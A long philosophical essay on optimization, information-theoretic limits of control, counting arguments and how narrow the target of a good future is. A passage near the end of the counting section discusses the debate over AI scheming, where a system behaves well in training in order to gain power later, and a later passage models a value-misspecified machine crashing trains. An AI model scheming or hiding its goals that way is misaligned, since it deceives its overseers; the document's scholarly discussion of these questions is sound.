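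This account grew out of a puzzle that James Clerk Maxwell posed in 1867. He imagined a tiny being, later known as Maxwell's demon, who operates a door between two chambers of gas. By letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, the demon makes one chamber hotter without doing any work, which seems to break the second law. Leo Szilard and Léon Brillouin replied that measuring the molecules must produce entropy. In 1982 Bennett argued that measurement can in principle be done without producing entropy, and that the necessary increase comes when the demon clears its memory to make room for new observations.

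The dispute continues. John Earman and John Norton objected that Landauer's principle can't be used to defend the second law if it depends on that law. Bennett concedes that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the law, but still finds it useful for explaining why the demon fails. Kastner thinks that measurement increases entropy after all, because of quantum uncertainty, while Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker hold that a working demon is possible. But nobody in this debate thinks the demon could sort molecules without knowing anything about them.

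### The cost in information

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much a controller needs to know. They measure uncertainty by *Shannon entropy*, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers it takes to pin down a system's state. This is 1 bit for a fair coin, 21.8 bits for ten well-shuffled books and zero for anything whose state is certain. Their theorem, from 2000, sets this limit:

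entropy removed ≤ the most that blind action could remove + information about the system

Blind action means acting without observing the system. The information term is the average amount by which knowing the controller's action reduces uncertainty about the system's starting state.

Suppose a coin is under a cup, and you can either turn it over or leave it alone. If you act blindly, the chance of heads remains one half. If you peek first, you gain 1 bit of information and can ensure heads, which removes 1 bit of entropy. If your peek is wrong one time in ten, you gain only 0.53 bits, and the coin ends up heads nine times out of ten, which removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

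The proof goes through the controller's actions one at a time. On the occasions when you turned the coin over, you did the same thing as a blind person who always turns it over, so you can't have removed more entropy than blind action allows. Peeking helped because it sorted the occasions into groups that had less uncertainty to begin with, and the average reduction in uncertainty from this sorting is the information term.

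Rearranging the ten shuffled books in the dark, whether by swapping the first with the fifth or reversing the whole row, leaves every order as likely as before. Blind rearrangement removes no entropy, so getting the alphabetical order for certain takes at least 21.8 bits of observation. Comparing two titles gives at most 1 bit because there are only two possible answers. No method can therefore guarantee a sorted shelf in fewer than 22 comparisons, and a known method never needs more. People notice the effort of making these comparisons, unlike the minimum energy use set by Landauer's principle.

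Blind action can reduce entropy a lot when the system already tends towards one outcome. A spring, for example, closes a door however far open it was. *Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, gives the extreme case of an environment that turns every starting state into the same final one. An observer might credit a clever controller even though a controller had nothing left to do. A large drop in entropy is therefore evidence of knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds what blind action could have achieved.

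The limit can also be loose. In one of the guide's examples, a computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits, and a player guesses the string. A correct guess changes the string to 00000, and a wrong one leaves it unchanged. A blind player can remove at most 1 bit of entropy, even with the most favorable starting probabilities. A player who sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. The theorem then implies that this player had at least 1.17 bits of information, although they had 4.

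Holding on to a state can require constant observation, just as someone guarding a sandcastle has to look for new damage after every wave. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, describes a simulation of a simple formula that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next. At some settings, the numbers jump around chaotically, and a controller made small adjustments to keep them near a target. At one setting, uncertainty about the number grew by a factor of about 1.5 at every step. By their theorem, the controller could then never hold the numbers in a band narrower than about 1.5 times the smallest difference its sensor could detect. With a sensor that rounded the numbers off, the bands in the simulation were only slightly wider than this. The jumping resumed as soon as the controller stopped.

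The theorem covers a single round of observing and acting. The version for many rounds is very weak, according to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), because it guarantees only that *some* strategy obeys the limit. Most attempts to steer something over a long period face this difficulty, but sorting books doesn't, because any series of rearrangements amounts to one big rearrangement.

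Touchette and Lloyd point out that their results don't rely on thermodynamics or any other physics. The results also don't depend on whether anyone likes the outcome. Putting the books in reverse alphabetical order takes 21.8 bits of observation, the same as putting them in alphabetical order. Some goals call for more uncertainty, and a card dealer who wants an unpredictable deck can shuffle it without looking at the cards.

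### Responses and levers

Knowing what is wrong doesn't help without a suitable response. A regulator can hold outcomes steady against many different disturbances only if it has enough different responses. The cybernetician Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

Suppose nine different winds can blow a boat off course, and the pilot has three rudder settings. At any one setting, each wind takes the boat to a different place. Even with perfect knowledge of the wind, the pilot can't reduce the number of possible destinations below three, because at least one setting has to be used for three or more of the winds. To put the bookshelf in order, a sorter has to be able to carry out 3,628,800 different rearrangements, one for each starting order. It can produce them all by repeatedly swapping neighboring books.

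Ashby's law agrees with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem here, because a choice among three settings can carry at most 1.6 bits of information about the wind. It also has a similar exception, since a pilot who drops anchor can hold the boat in one place with a single response, whatever the wind.

Wentworth guessed on LessWrong that each extra bit of observation adds at most one bit of optimization. He measured optimization here by how much an onlooker could learn about someone's goal from the outcome. That amount is large if the person can bring about whichever of many outcomes they choose.

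The guess was wrong. The counterexample is a channel that carries a million-bit message, but only for someone who enters a random 50-bit password. Someone who knows the password can send all million bits, while someone who doesn't can expect to send about a billionth of a bit, so 50 bits of observation can add far more than 50 bits of optimization. Even one bit of observation can add far more than one bit of optimization. Suppose a channel accepts a 100-bit number only if its last digit matches a hidden bit. Someone who knows the hidden bit can send 99 bits each time, while someone who doesn't can send only about 50 on average. Wentworth came to expect that one bit of observation can at most roughly double the amount of optimization, but he had no proof, and other readers doubted there was any fixed limit.

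This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Suppose a safe has a 50-bit code that lets you overwrite a million random bits stored inside. The theorem's blind term covers every possible starting distribution, including one where the code is certain to be the number that someone who knows nothing about it always enters. That person would remove a million bits of entropy without looking, so the theorem already allows for everything the safe can do.

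How much observation it takes to reach a rare state therefore depends on which levers already exist. A shelf of books has none, so sorting it takes one bit of observation for every bit of order. A safe has a lever because somebody built one into it. Some levers also occur in nature. A few pages of notes about a catalyst can help a chemist make fertilizer for millions of people, because nitrogen reacts the same way everywhere.

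## Does counting possible states show that good ones are unlikely?

Pinker's remark that things can go wrong in far more ways than they can go right is a *counting argument*. People who make this kind of argument reason that because only a few of the possible outcomes are good, a good one is unlikely unless somebody aims for it.

Counting outcomes doesn't establish how probable each one is, so the conclusion that good ones are unlikely needs a further premise. The simplest is that every outcome is equally likely, but a much weaker premise is enough. Suppose one outcome in a million is good, and each good outcome is a thousand times as likely as each bad one. The chance of a good outcome is still only about one in a thousand. A critic who rejects the conclusion has to show a bias towards good outcomes that is nearly as large as the ratio of bad outcomes to good ones.

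People who leave this premise unstated usually rely on the *principle of indifference*, which says that if you know of no reason to expect one possibility more than another, you should give them equal probabilities. Leibniz stated a version in 1678 and thought metaphysics could prove it. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name in 1921, though he was one of its critics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*.

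The principle works well for a prize behind one of three doors, and for dice. But Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, points out that dice give equal chances because people make them perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, add that the principle fails for the same dice if we count angles instead of faces. A die in the air can be at any angle, and almost none of those angles would put a face flat on the table. Yet dice almost always end up flat, because of gravity and the table.

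An inference from a count can be correct and still not identify what caused the outcome. In *Indifference*, Bas van Fraassen (1989) describes a 1730s calculation by the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. The six planets then known all orbit within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the sun's equator, although a tilt could be as large as 90 degrees. Bernoulli treated every tilt as equally likely, so the chance of an orbit being that close to the plane was 1 in 12 for each planet and about 3 in 10 million for all six. He concluded that something other than chance had lined them up.

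Bernoulli was right. His figure comes to 21.5 bits, almost the same as for sorting the ten books. But astronomers now think the planets formed from a disc of gas and dust spinning around the young sun, so an undirected process produced their arrangement.

### The cube factory

Van Fraassen's best-known example is a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. We know nothing else about it. What is the chance that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm? The answer depends on which quantity we assume to be evenly spread:

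| Evenly spread quantity | Largest cube | Cube with a 1 cm edge | Chance of a cube this small | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | 2 cm | 1 cm | 1/2 | 1 |
| Area of a face | 4 cm² | 1 cm² | 1/4 | 2 |
| Volume | 8 cm³ | 1 cm³ | 1/8 | 3 |

Each row describes the same cubes. A buyer who wants small ones could score the same delivery at 1, 2 or 3 bits, depending on which row they use. Other powers of the length would give small cubes any probability between 0 and 1.

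Knowing how the factory works would settle the matter. If a machine cuts each cube to a random edge length, the answer is 1/2. If workers pour a random amount of molten iron into an adjustable mold, it is 1/8. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope quote, would apply the principle only to the quantity that explains the others. This is sensible, but it requires knowing how the factory works, and the principle was supposed to help people who don't. Some people call the question badly posed and ask which quantity is random. Van Fraassen similarly replies that once they are told, they no longer need the principle.

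The physicist E. T. Jaynes attempted a more ambitious solution by looking for changes that make no difference to a problem. If it doesn't matter whether we measure the cubes in centimeters or inches, then every doubling in size should get the same probability, so an edge between 1 and 2 cm is as likely as one between 2 and 4 cm. For cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, the chance that an edge is at most 2 cm is then 63 percent, whether we work with lengths or areas.

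But this rule fails for a glass that holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The chance that the mixture is at least half water is 27 percent if we apply the rule to water's share of the total, but 50 percent if we apply it to the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes accepted that this problem remained ambiguous.

Such reasoning does sometimes predict what happens. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon calculated the chance that a needle dropped on a floor marked with parallel lines two needle lengths apart would cross a line. He assumed that all angles of the needle, and all distances from the nearest line, were equally likely, and got 1/π, or about 32 percent. People who have tried it got results very close to this. If he had assumed that all distances the needle could extend towards the line were equally likely, instead of all angles, he would have got 25 percent.

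Buffon's choice is well justified because his answer stays the same if somebody turns the floor. But van Fraassen calls it "purely contingent" whether nature fits probabilities chosen this way. A machine that always dropped the needle parallel to the lines would hardly ever make it cross one.

### A bias can outweigh a count

Suppose a librarian puts the ten books back in alphabetical order on half of all nights and leaves them thoroughly shuffled on the others. Finding the shelf in order then counts as 1 bit, not 21.8. The librarian has made the alphabetical order about 3.6 million times as likely as any other single order, which offsets the fact that the other orders outnumber it by about 3.6 million to one. An eleventh book would raise the number of possible orders to almost 40 million, but the chance of finding the shelf in order would stay at one half as long as the librarian still sorted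 it on half of all nights.

The bias can also come from an object that nobody would call an optimizer. *Defining optimization* gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a tiny part of the space it could otherwise spread through, much as a bowl brings a marble to rest at the bottom.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to a common creationist objection to evolution. Creationists count a protein's possible amino acid sequences, say that hardly any of them work, and conclude that nature could never have found a working one at random. A chain of 100 amino acids does have about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. But natural selection keeps sequences that already work and spreads the occasional variant that works better, rather than picking whole sequences from all the possible ones, so we can infer little about its chances of success from the number of possibilities.

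### What entitles physicists to count

Physicists count states too, and gases behave as they predict. Their way of counting can be defended by how particles move. They describe each particle by its position and momentum. Under the laws of mechanics, a group of states keeps the same total volume in these coordinates as it changes over time, so probability that starts evenly spread stays evenly spread. This isn't true of coordinates in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics*, Boltzmann's method of counting works only with a grid laid along positions and momenta.

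But Boltzmann's method would pick out an equilibrium state even if no particle ever moved. To connect the count with behavior, physicists can assume that a system is *ergodic*, which means that in the long run, the fraction of time it spends in any region of its state space equals the fraction of the space that region takes up. For example, if a third of the states are of some kind, an ergodic system will be in one of them a third of the time.

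Many systems aren't ergodic. The molecules of a solid vibrate around fixed positions, so the solid visits only a small part of its state space. Some physicists and philosophers therefore prefer to argue that equilibrium states are so typical that a system can't avoid ending up in one. Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, distinguished three versions of this explanation and rejected two because they ignore how the system moves. Others deny that the explanation needs to include this. So experts disagree about how much counting states can explain, even for a gas.

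Physicists also had to find out by experiment which arrangements to count. If two particles can each be in one of two states, and we treat them as separate individuals, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a state in half of them. If swapping the particles makes no difference, there are three arrangements, and the particles share a state in two thirds of them. If the particles also can never share a state, there is one arrangement. Photons follow the rule with three arrangements, and electrons follow the rule with one. No known particles follow the rule with four, although it may look the most natural.

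### Counting histories

Nobody has a comparable defense for counting the possible histories of a civilization, and there is no agreed list of them. One person might treat extinction as a single outcome, while another might count trillions of extinctions, one for every arrangement of the matter left behind. Flourishing could also be counted as one outcome or as trillions.

A civilization's history also happens only once, and some events in it, such as extinction, are permanent. It would therefore be wrong to assume ergodicity, since a civilization doesn't move back and forth among its possible states as a gas does. People could check the answer to Buffon's needle problem by throwing needles many times, but nobody can rerun history to check a guess.

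A proposal that the philosopher David Albert calls the Mentaculus comes closest to giving probabilities for whole histories. It combines the laws of motion with the assumption that the universe began in a particular state of low entropy, and spreads probability evenly over all exact arrangements of particles that fit this beginning. Together, these assumptions assign a probability to any statement about the history of the world, including the history of civilizations.

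John Earman, a philosopher of physics, called the assumption that the early universe had low entropy in Boltzmann's sense "not even false", because the claim has no clear meaning in general relativity.

But the Mentaculus wouldn't support the counting argument even if Albert were right. It spreads probability evenly over the ways the world could have *started*. The chance of a good future is then the share of those beginnings that lead to one, which could be large even if very few of the possible end states are good. Huemer's rule also favors spreading probability over beginnings, since earlier conditions explain later ones. Nobody can calculate this share, so the Mentaculus gives no figure for how likely a good future is.

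### Which default?

Yudkowsky's measure can take all of this into account through the default distribution, but somebody has to supply that distribution. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a commenter called this "the entire problem". Anyone who can explain how we know that a taco is less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley already understands what makes some outcomes harder to reach than others, which is close to what we were supposed to learn from the measure. Another commenter worried that for someone who knew everything, no outcome would be surprising, so nothing would count as an optimizer.

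Defenders replied that the measure is meant to be relative to a *prior*, the probabilities someone starts out with for a world without the optimizer. We can estimate these even when we know the optimizer exists. Suppose the owner of a tidying robot thinks the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits, however sure the owner was that it would succeed. Someone who distrusts imagined alternatives could set up the same mess twice, use the robot only once, and compare the results.

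Counting outcomes without considering what happens by default would make the problem worse. Another participant imagined a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics continue to hold in one and break in a huge number of others. Someone who wants the laws to hold gets their wish every day, and by a plain count this would be an enormous feat of optimization.

The defenders' reply is convincing for a messy room, where we can compare what happens with and without the robot. Nobody can make that comparison for a whole society, and people may also disagree about what the default should leave out.

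Pinker's claim that poverty is the default makes sense if the default is a world where nobody works. But to judge whether somebody needs to steer society as a whole, we should imagine a world that lacks only that steering. People there would still grow food, nurse the sick and mend their roofs for their own reasons. Counting the ways to arrange matter leaves out these efforts as well as the steering, so it can make a good outcome without steering look much less likely than it is.

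### The dispute about AI goals

The best-known test of counting arguments concerns *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can later gain power for its own ends. In a report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument that a very wide range of goals could lead a system to scheme, while a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope answered with a parody. A neural network can learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. Practically all the functions that fit those examples get most other sums wrong, so by the same reasoning the network should fail on new sums, but such networks succeed. Critics replied that this was the wrong count, because a simple function corresponds to many more settings of a network's internal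 numbers than a complicated one does. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, added that good performance in training can't rule out scheming, because a capable schemer would give the right answers whatever its goal was. In May 2026, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* renewed the criticism, arguing that talk of "random" goals means nothing until we know how training selects them. When a commenter objected that friendly goals are rare by almost any reasonable measure, the author replied that hardly any of the possible genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author did allow that counting provides some evidence, though less of it the further the count is from how training really works. That seems right, so the disagreement is mostly about what training favors.

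### What a count is good for

Counting possible states shows how strongly a process must favor one of them to make it likely. For ten books to end up in alphabetical order, the required factor is about 3.6 million, and anyone who knows the alphabet can provide that much bias by sorting them. We have to study a process to find out whether it has such a bias.

People are right to expect an abandoned house to fall down, because rain gets through the roof and rots the timber, and the weather doesn't repair the damage. The reason isn't that there are more possible heaps of rubble than possible houses. A surveyor can estimate how many years the roof has left by inspecting it, but not by counting possible heaps. The claim that good futures are unlikely by default needs the same kind of evidence about societies, including what damages the things people value and how quickly anyone repairs them.

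## How narrow is the target of a very good future?

The chance of a good future depends partly on how much has to go right before a future counts as good. Someone who would be happy with any peaceful and prosperous world has a large target. Yudkowsky thought the target was tiny, and argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the minds that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He hoped for strange beings with pleasures and projects that nobody today could understand, but he thought even they would exist only if somebody who wanted such a future was in control.

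To make his case, Yudkowsky imagined minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind that never gets bored might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends without caring whether it really does either, and so spend eternity enjoying illusions. A third might value discoveries but not conscious experience, and fill the universe with achievements that nobody enjoys (though he wasn't sure that such a mind is possible). He concluded that losing any one of several human values would ruin the future, though he didn't claim this about all of them.

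The argument assumes that a single goal, pursued as far as possible, will determine the whole future. This matters because a person who minds repetition a little less than their neighbors doesn't replay one experience forever. Yudkowsky also assumed that intelligence alone doesn't lead a mind to share human values, and he regarded boredom as a quirk of our evolution. He held that valuable things appear only because somebody who values them acts to create them, which is a strong form of premise 3. The baker who works only for the money is at most a partial counterexample, because the customers want the bread.

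Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole value, which is a special kind of error. Carlsmith credits this objection to Katja Grace and adds that Yudkowsky sometimes made the broader claim that even slight changes to an exact description of happiness would quickly destroy its worth. But the three imaginary minds don't support that claim.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study the effects of small errors in a machine's values. People score every state of a finite world between 0 and 1, and a machine with slightly different scores then optimizes without limit. In one example, the machine controls two railway switches with four possible settings. Its scores match people's for three of them, but it gives the fourth, a crash, a score of 1 instead of 0, so it crashes the trains. The paper proves that if people rate no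 state as perfect, one wrong score can be enough to bring about the worst outcome, however many states there are. Each state that people do rate as perfect generally raises the number of errors required by one, because the machine has to underrate all the perfect states as well as overrate the worst one. People are therefore safer when they rate more states as perfect. The theorems show that a small error can be catastrophic, but not that it usually is. If the machine had instead slightly underrated one of the harmless settings, it would not have crashed the trains.

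### A scale for futures

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) makes the question more precise by putting futures on a scale. Near-term extinction has a value of 0, and the *best feasible future* has a value of 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. Any other future has a value of *p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach to utilities.

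A *eutopia* is a future worth at least 0.9, and a *mostly-great future* is one worth at least 0.5. To be mostly great, a future must be at least as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Most people would much rather have a wonderful world for certain than toss that coin, which suggests that many wonderful worlds are mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree, though they accept that their view isn't obvious. If they are right, many worlds that seem wonderful are worse than a gamble with a 60 percent chance of eutopia and a 40 percent chance of extinction, and we should hope for the gamble instead. They add that hoping for a gamble doesn't entitle anyone to take it on everyone's behalf.

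Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask what share of futures, weighted by probability, would be mostly great if humanity survived but nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever that is. This distribution is a reasonable default because it leaves out only extra effort to steer toward that outcome. They call a moral view *fussy* if it makes this share very small, for example less than 1 percent, and *easygoing* if it makes the share large.

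A 1 percent chance corresponds to about 6.6 bits. A target that narrow is still far easier to hit by default than the alphabetical order of ten shuffled books, which corresponds to 21.8 bits.

### What could be wrong with a wonderful world?

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a *common-sense utopia* in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily on Earth or beyond and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Someone with an easygoing liberal outlook, who mainly wants people to live as they choose, would call this future at least mostly great.

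But such a world could have serious flaws that few of its inhabitants would notice, such as being the wrong size. If the value of good lives adds up, a flourishing galaxy could be billions of times better than a flourishing solar system, but the people in the solar system would have no complaint, since a larger society wouldn't make them any better off. On other views about population, a small number of very happy people would be far better than a vast number of modestly happy ones.

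Another possible flaw is the mistreatment of digital beings, which might come to outnumber people. If people own digital beings like software, those beings may be much worse off than they could have been, even if they are content, or the ownership may be wrong in itself. But if digital beings get full voting rights, they could soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values matter in a special way.

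A society could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only pleasant experience matters, people who spend their lives striving and learning are wasting resources that could have produced far more bliss. But if friendship and achievement matter too, a universe of blissful machines would lack almost everything worth having.

History gives some reason to take hidden flaws seriously. Since agriculture began, most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. Today, tens of billions of farmed animals a year live in misery, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may cancel out most of the gains in human wellbeing.

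Still, each of these is a flaw only if a particular moral theory is right. A liberal who cares about people living as they choose can deny that a larger population would be better. The examples show that wealth and freedom don't settle every moral question, but they don't show how likely a society is to get these questions wrong, or how much it would lose if it did.

### Five factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a single flaw may do so much damage because the value of the future comes from multiplying several factors together. They compare this to someone whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression. This person's wellbeing may be closer to the average than to that of the happiest people.

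In one toy model, a future gets a score between 0 and 1 for each factor. Every score is equally likely, the factors are independent, and the future's value is the product of its scores. Each score averages one half, so with five factors the average value is (1/2)⁵, about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034, but one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

The toy model uses the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, so a mostly-great future needs half of 0.48, or 0.24. The chance that the product of the five scores is greater than some number *x* is:

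1 − *x*(1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + *L*³/6 + *L*⁴/24), where *L* = −ln *x*

For *x* = 0.24, this gives about 1.5 percent, which is 6 bits. The formal definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which raises the top value to 0.64, and only about 0.6 percent of futures are worth at least half that much.

Most of this narrowness comes from multiplying. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has a product of 0.07 but an average of 0.74. Different ways of combining the same kind of scores give very different targets:

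| Value of the future | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Share worth at least half of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of five independent scores | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Lowest of five independent scores | 0.17 | 0.75 | 10% |
| Product of five scores that are always equal | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Average of five independent scores | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

If a future's value is the average of the values of its features, more than two thirds of futures are mostly great. If a future is only as good as its worst feature, the target is still about six times as large as when we multiply those values.

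Whether to multiply seems to depend on the factor. If nobody is conscious, nobody can enjoy anything, so a zero there plausibly leaves the future with no value. But a world without great art would still have friendship and good food, which is more like losing one item from a sum.

The table's third row shows why independence also matters. A society that thinks carefully about digital beings will probably also think carefully about population, so its scores may rise and fall together. In the discussion under the summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), Moorhouse noted that such correlation can greatly increase the expected value of the future without improving the average score on any factor.

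The model also uses the principle of indifference to treat all scores as equally likely. If abundance and freedom guaranteed at least 0.88 on every factor, the product could never fall below 0.52, and every future would be mostly great. On the other hand, the model has no negative scores, so it leaves out futures that are worse than extinction.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also make a case that doesn't depend on the toy model, based on how much more good a civilization could do with more resources. On a *linear* view, such as total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, twice the resources can do about twice as much good, without limit. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on this view a perfect society that filled the Milky Way and left the others empty would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

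A civilization that uses all the galaxies but gets only a tenth of the possible value out of each one ends up with a future worth 0.1. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all others. They cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Bertrand Russell's claim that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though they suspect he was exaggerating. This is thin evidence about what future minds could experience, but on a linear view, their argument only requires that people who aren't looking for the most valuable use of matter are unlikely to happen on one at least half as good.

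Linear views also imply that a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd. One way to avoid this implication is a *bounded* view, on which value can approach a ceiling but never pass it.

For example, suppose *x* units of good are worth *x* ÷ (*x* + 1), so the ceiling is 1. If humanity could create 10 units but creates only 5, it still gets 92 percent of the achievable value (0.83 out of 0.91). The view therefore seems easygoing when we count only what humanity creates. But if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, we also have to count the good created by any alien civilizations. If they have already created 1,000 units, adding 5 more gains only slightly over 50 percent of the value that adding 10 would. The curve is almost straight by then, so this kind of bounded view is in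 practice linear and just as fussy.

To avoid this, a view can apply the ceiling only to the difference that humanity makes. The ceiling also has to be low enough for humanity to get near it. The result then depends on how the view combines good and bad. It can put each through the curve *separately* and then subtract, or subtract first and put the remainder through the curve, which treats them *jointly*:

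| Humanity creates | Separately | Jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 5 units of good, none of bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |

A view that treats goods and bads separately is fussy, because even a small amount of bad does a lot of damage. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star has half the maximum possible value. If a civilization fills 10²² stars and puts one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use, that is still a whole star system's worth of bad. It lowers the value of the future to just under half the maximum, so the future is no longer mostly great.

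Joint treatment of goods and bads is easygoing, since enough good can make up for a lot of bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that it makes the value of the future depend on tiny changes. If misery and happiness exactly canceled out across millions of galaxies, so that the total was no better than extinction, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star could make the entire future mostly great. Joint treatment also has trouble with very bad futures. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, a small chance of a terrible one can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, and the view may favor extinction. If there is a limit, somebody in a terrible world could justify risking vastly more suffering for a chance of a modest improvement.

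A commenter, OscarD, proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a bounded function of the number of people. One extra happy star system would then make almost no difference to the value of a huge mixed universe. MacAskill agreed that this solves the first problem and said that Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. But he said the view would still need to apply only to humanity's contribution and would probably still favor near-term extinction.

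Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views make up a small share of the possible views and are not very plausible. Their small share shouldn't count for much, because we can't tell how likely a moral theory is to be right by counting its rivals. The specific objections to easygoing views are stronger, but the implication of linear views about 0.001 percent gambles is also hard to accept. Someone could reasonably find it worse than anything that follows from an easygoing view.

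### Doubts about the scale

People who aren't sure which view is right could average the values that the views assign to a future. In an example from *No Easy Eutopia*, someone gives equal credence to three views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the one linear view and 0.8 on each of the two bounded views, so its average value is 0.53, which counts as mostly great.

But this method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill reject. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight when choosing between options of a fixed size, merely because the best possible future turned out to be so much better.

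They prefer methods that give the linear view more influence, but these methods disagree. In their example, a cautious plan has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 percent chance each of eutopia and extinction, while a bolder plan has a 70 percent chance of eutopia, 20 percent of extinction and 10 percent of dystopia. One method slightly favors the cautious plan, and the other strongly favors the bolder one. They don't claim to have settled the matter, so an uncertain person can't be sure whether common-sense utopia counts as mostly great.

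A future can also score low on this scale without being bad. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Moorhouse wrote that the framing has a "missing mood", because it can make a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value sound barren. Such a future could still be far better than the world today, with real joy and freedom. So even if mostly-great futures are rare, futures that nearly everyone alive today would welcome might be common. Moorhouse also thought that some easygoing outlooks were "not totally doomed", such as wanting only one's own corner of the universe to go well and the rest to avoid anything repugnant.

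The size of the target affects what people should work on. In *Better Futures* (2025), the series to which *No Easy Eutopia* belongs, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and that a future in which it survives will be worth 0.1 on average, where the best possible future is worth 1. Guaranteeing survival would then add 0.02 to the expected value of the future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. MacAskill doesn't conclude that improving the future should take priority over survival, because improving it may be much harder.

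The researcher Carl Shulman objected to this use of fragility. If the future's value is the product of many factors, people who improve one gain very little, because they will still get most of the others wrong. With a hundred factors like those in the toy model, perfecting one would double the expected value, but only from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹. Shulman would rather protect futures in which things tend to go right anyway, for instance by preventing a mad dictatorship. MacAskill replied that the argument works for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five, where doubling the value takes it from 1/32 to 1/16. He added that people might be able to improve several factors together.

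In the 2026 thread, another reader accepted that the target is narrow but questioned whether anyone should aim for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill had compared a near-best future to an island that a ship might fail to reach. The reader preferred to improve the ship, so that society keeps moving to better waters even if it never finds the island. MacAskill's own position is closer to this than the metaphor suggests. He thinks that we have almost no idea what the best future looks like and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He wants society to reach a state from which it can work out where to go, which he calls "viatopia". He and Moorhouse also don't conclude that humanity will probably miss the target because it is narrow, since people might reach it by coming to agree on what is best or by trading with each other.

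### Fragility between people

Yudkowsky worried about minds very different from ours. His standard example of a worthless future is a universe filled with paperclips by a machine that has no other goal. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why the same argument shouldn't apply between humans. If a powerful optimizer with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, then my neighbor's values may be wrong enough to ruin it for me.

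Yudkowsky's examples of bad futures include endlessly repeated bliss and wonderful experiences that have no contact with reality. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept such a future. If they would still want it after careful reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard a future shaped by their values would lose nearly everything of worth. Two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might also each regard a universe full of the other's preferred pleasure as a waste.

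People with different principles usually agree about everyday cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then end up far apart. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, can support the same charities as a negative utilitarian, who wants only to remove suffering. With unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, whereas the negative utilitarian would empty it of anything that could suffer.

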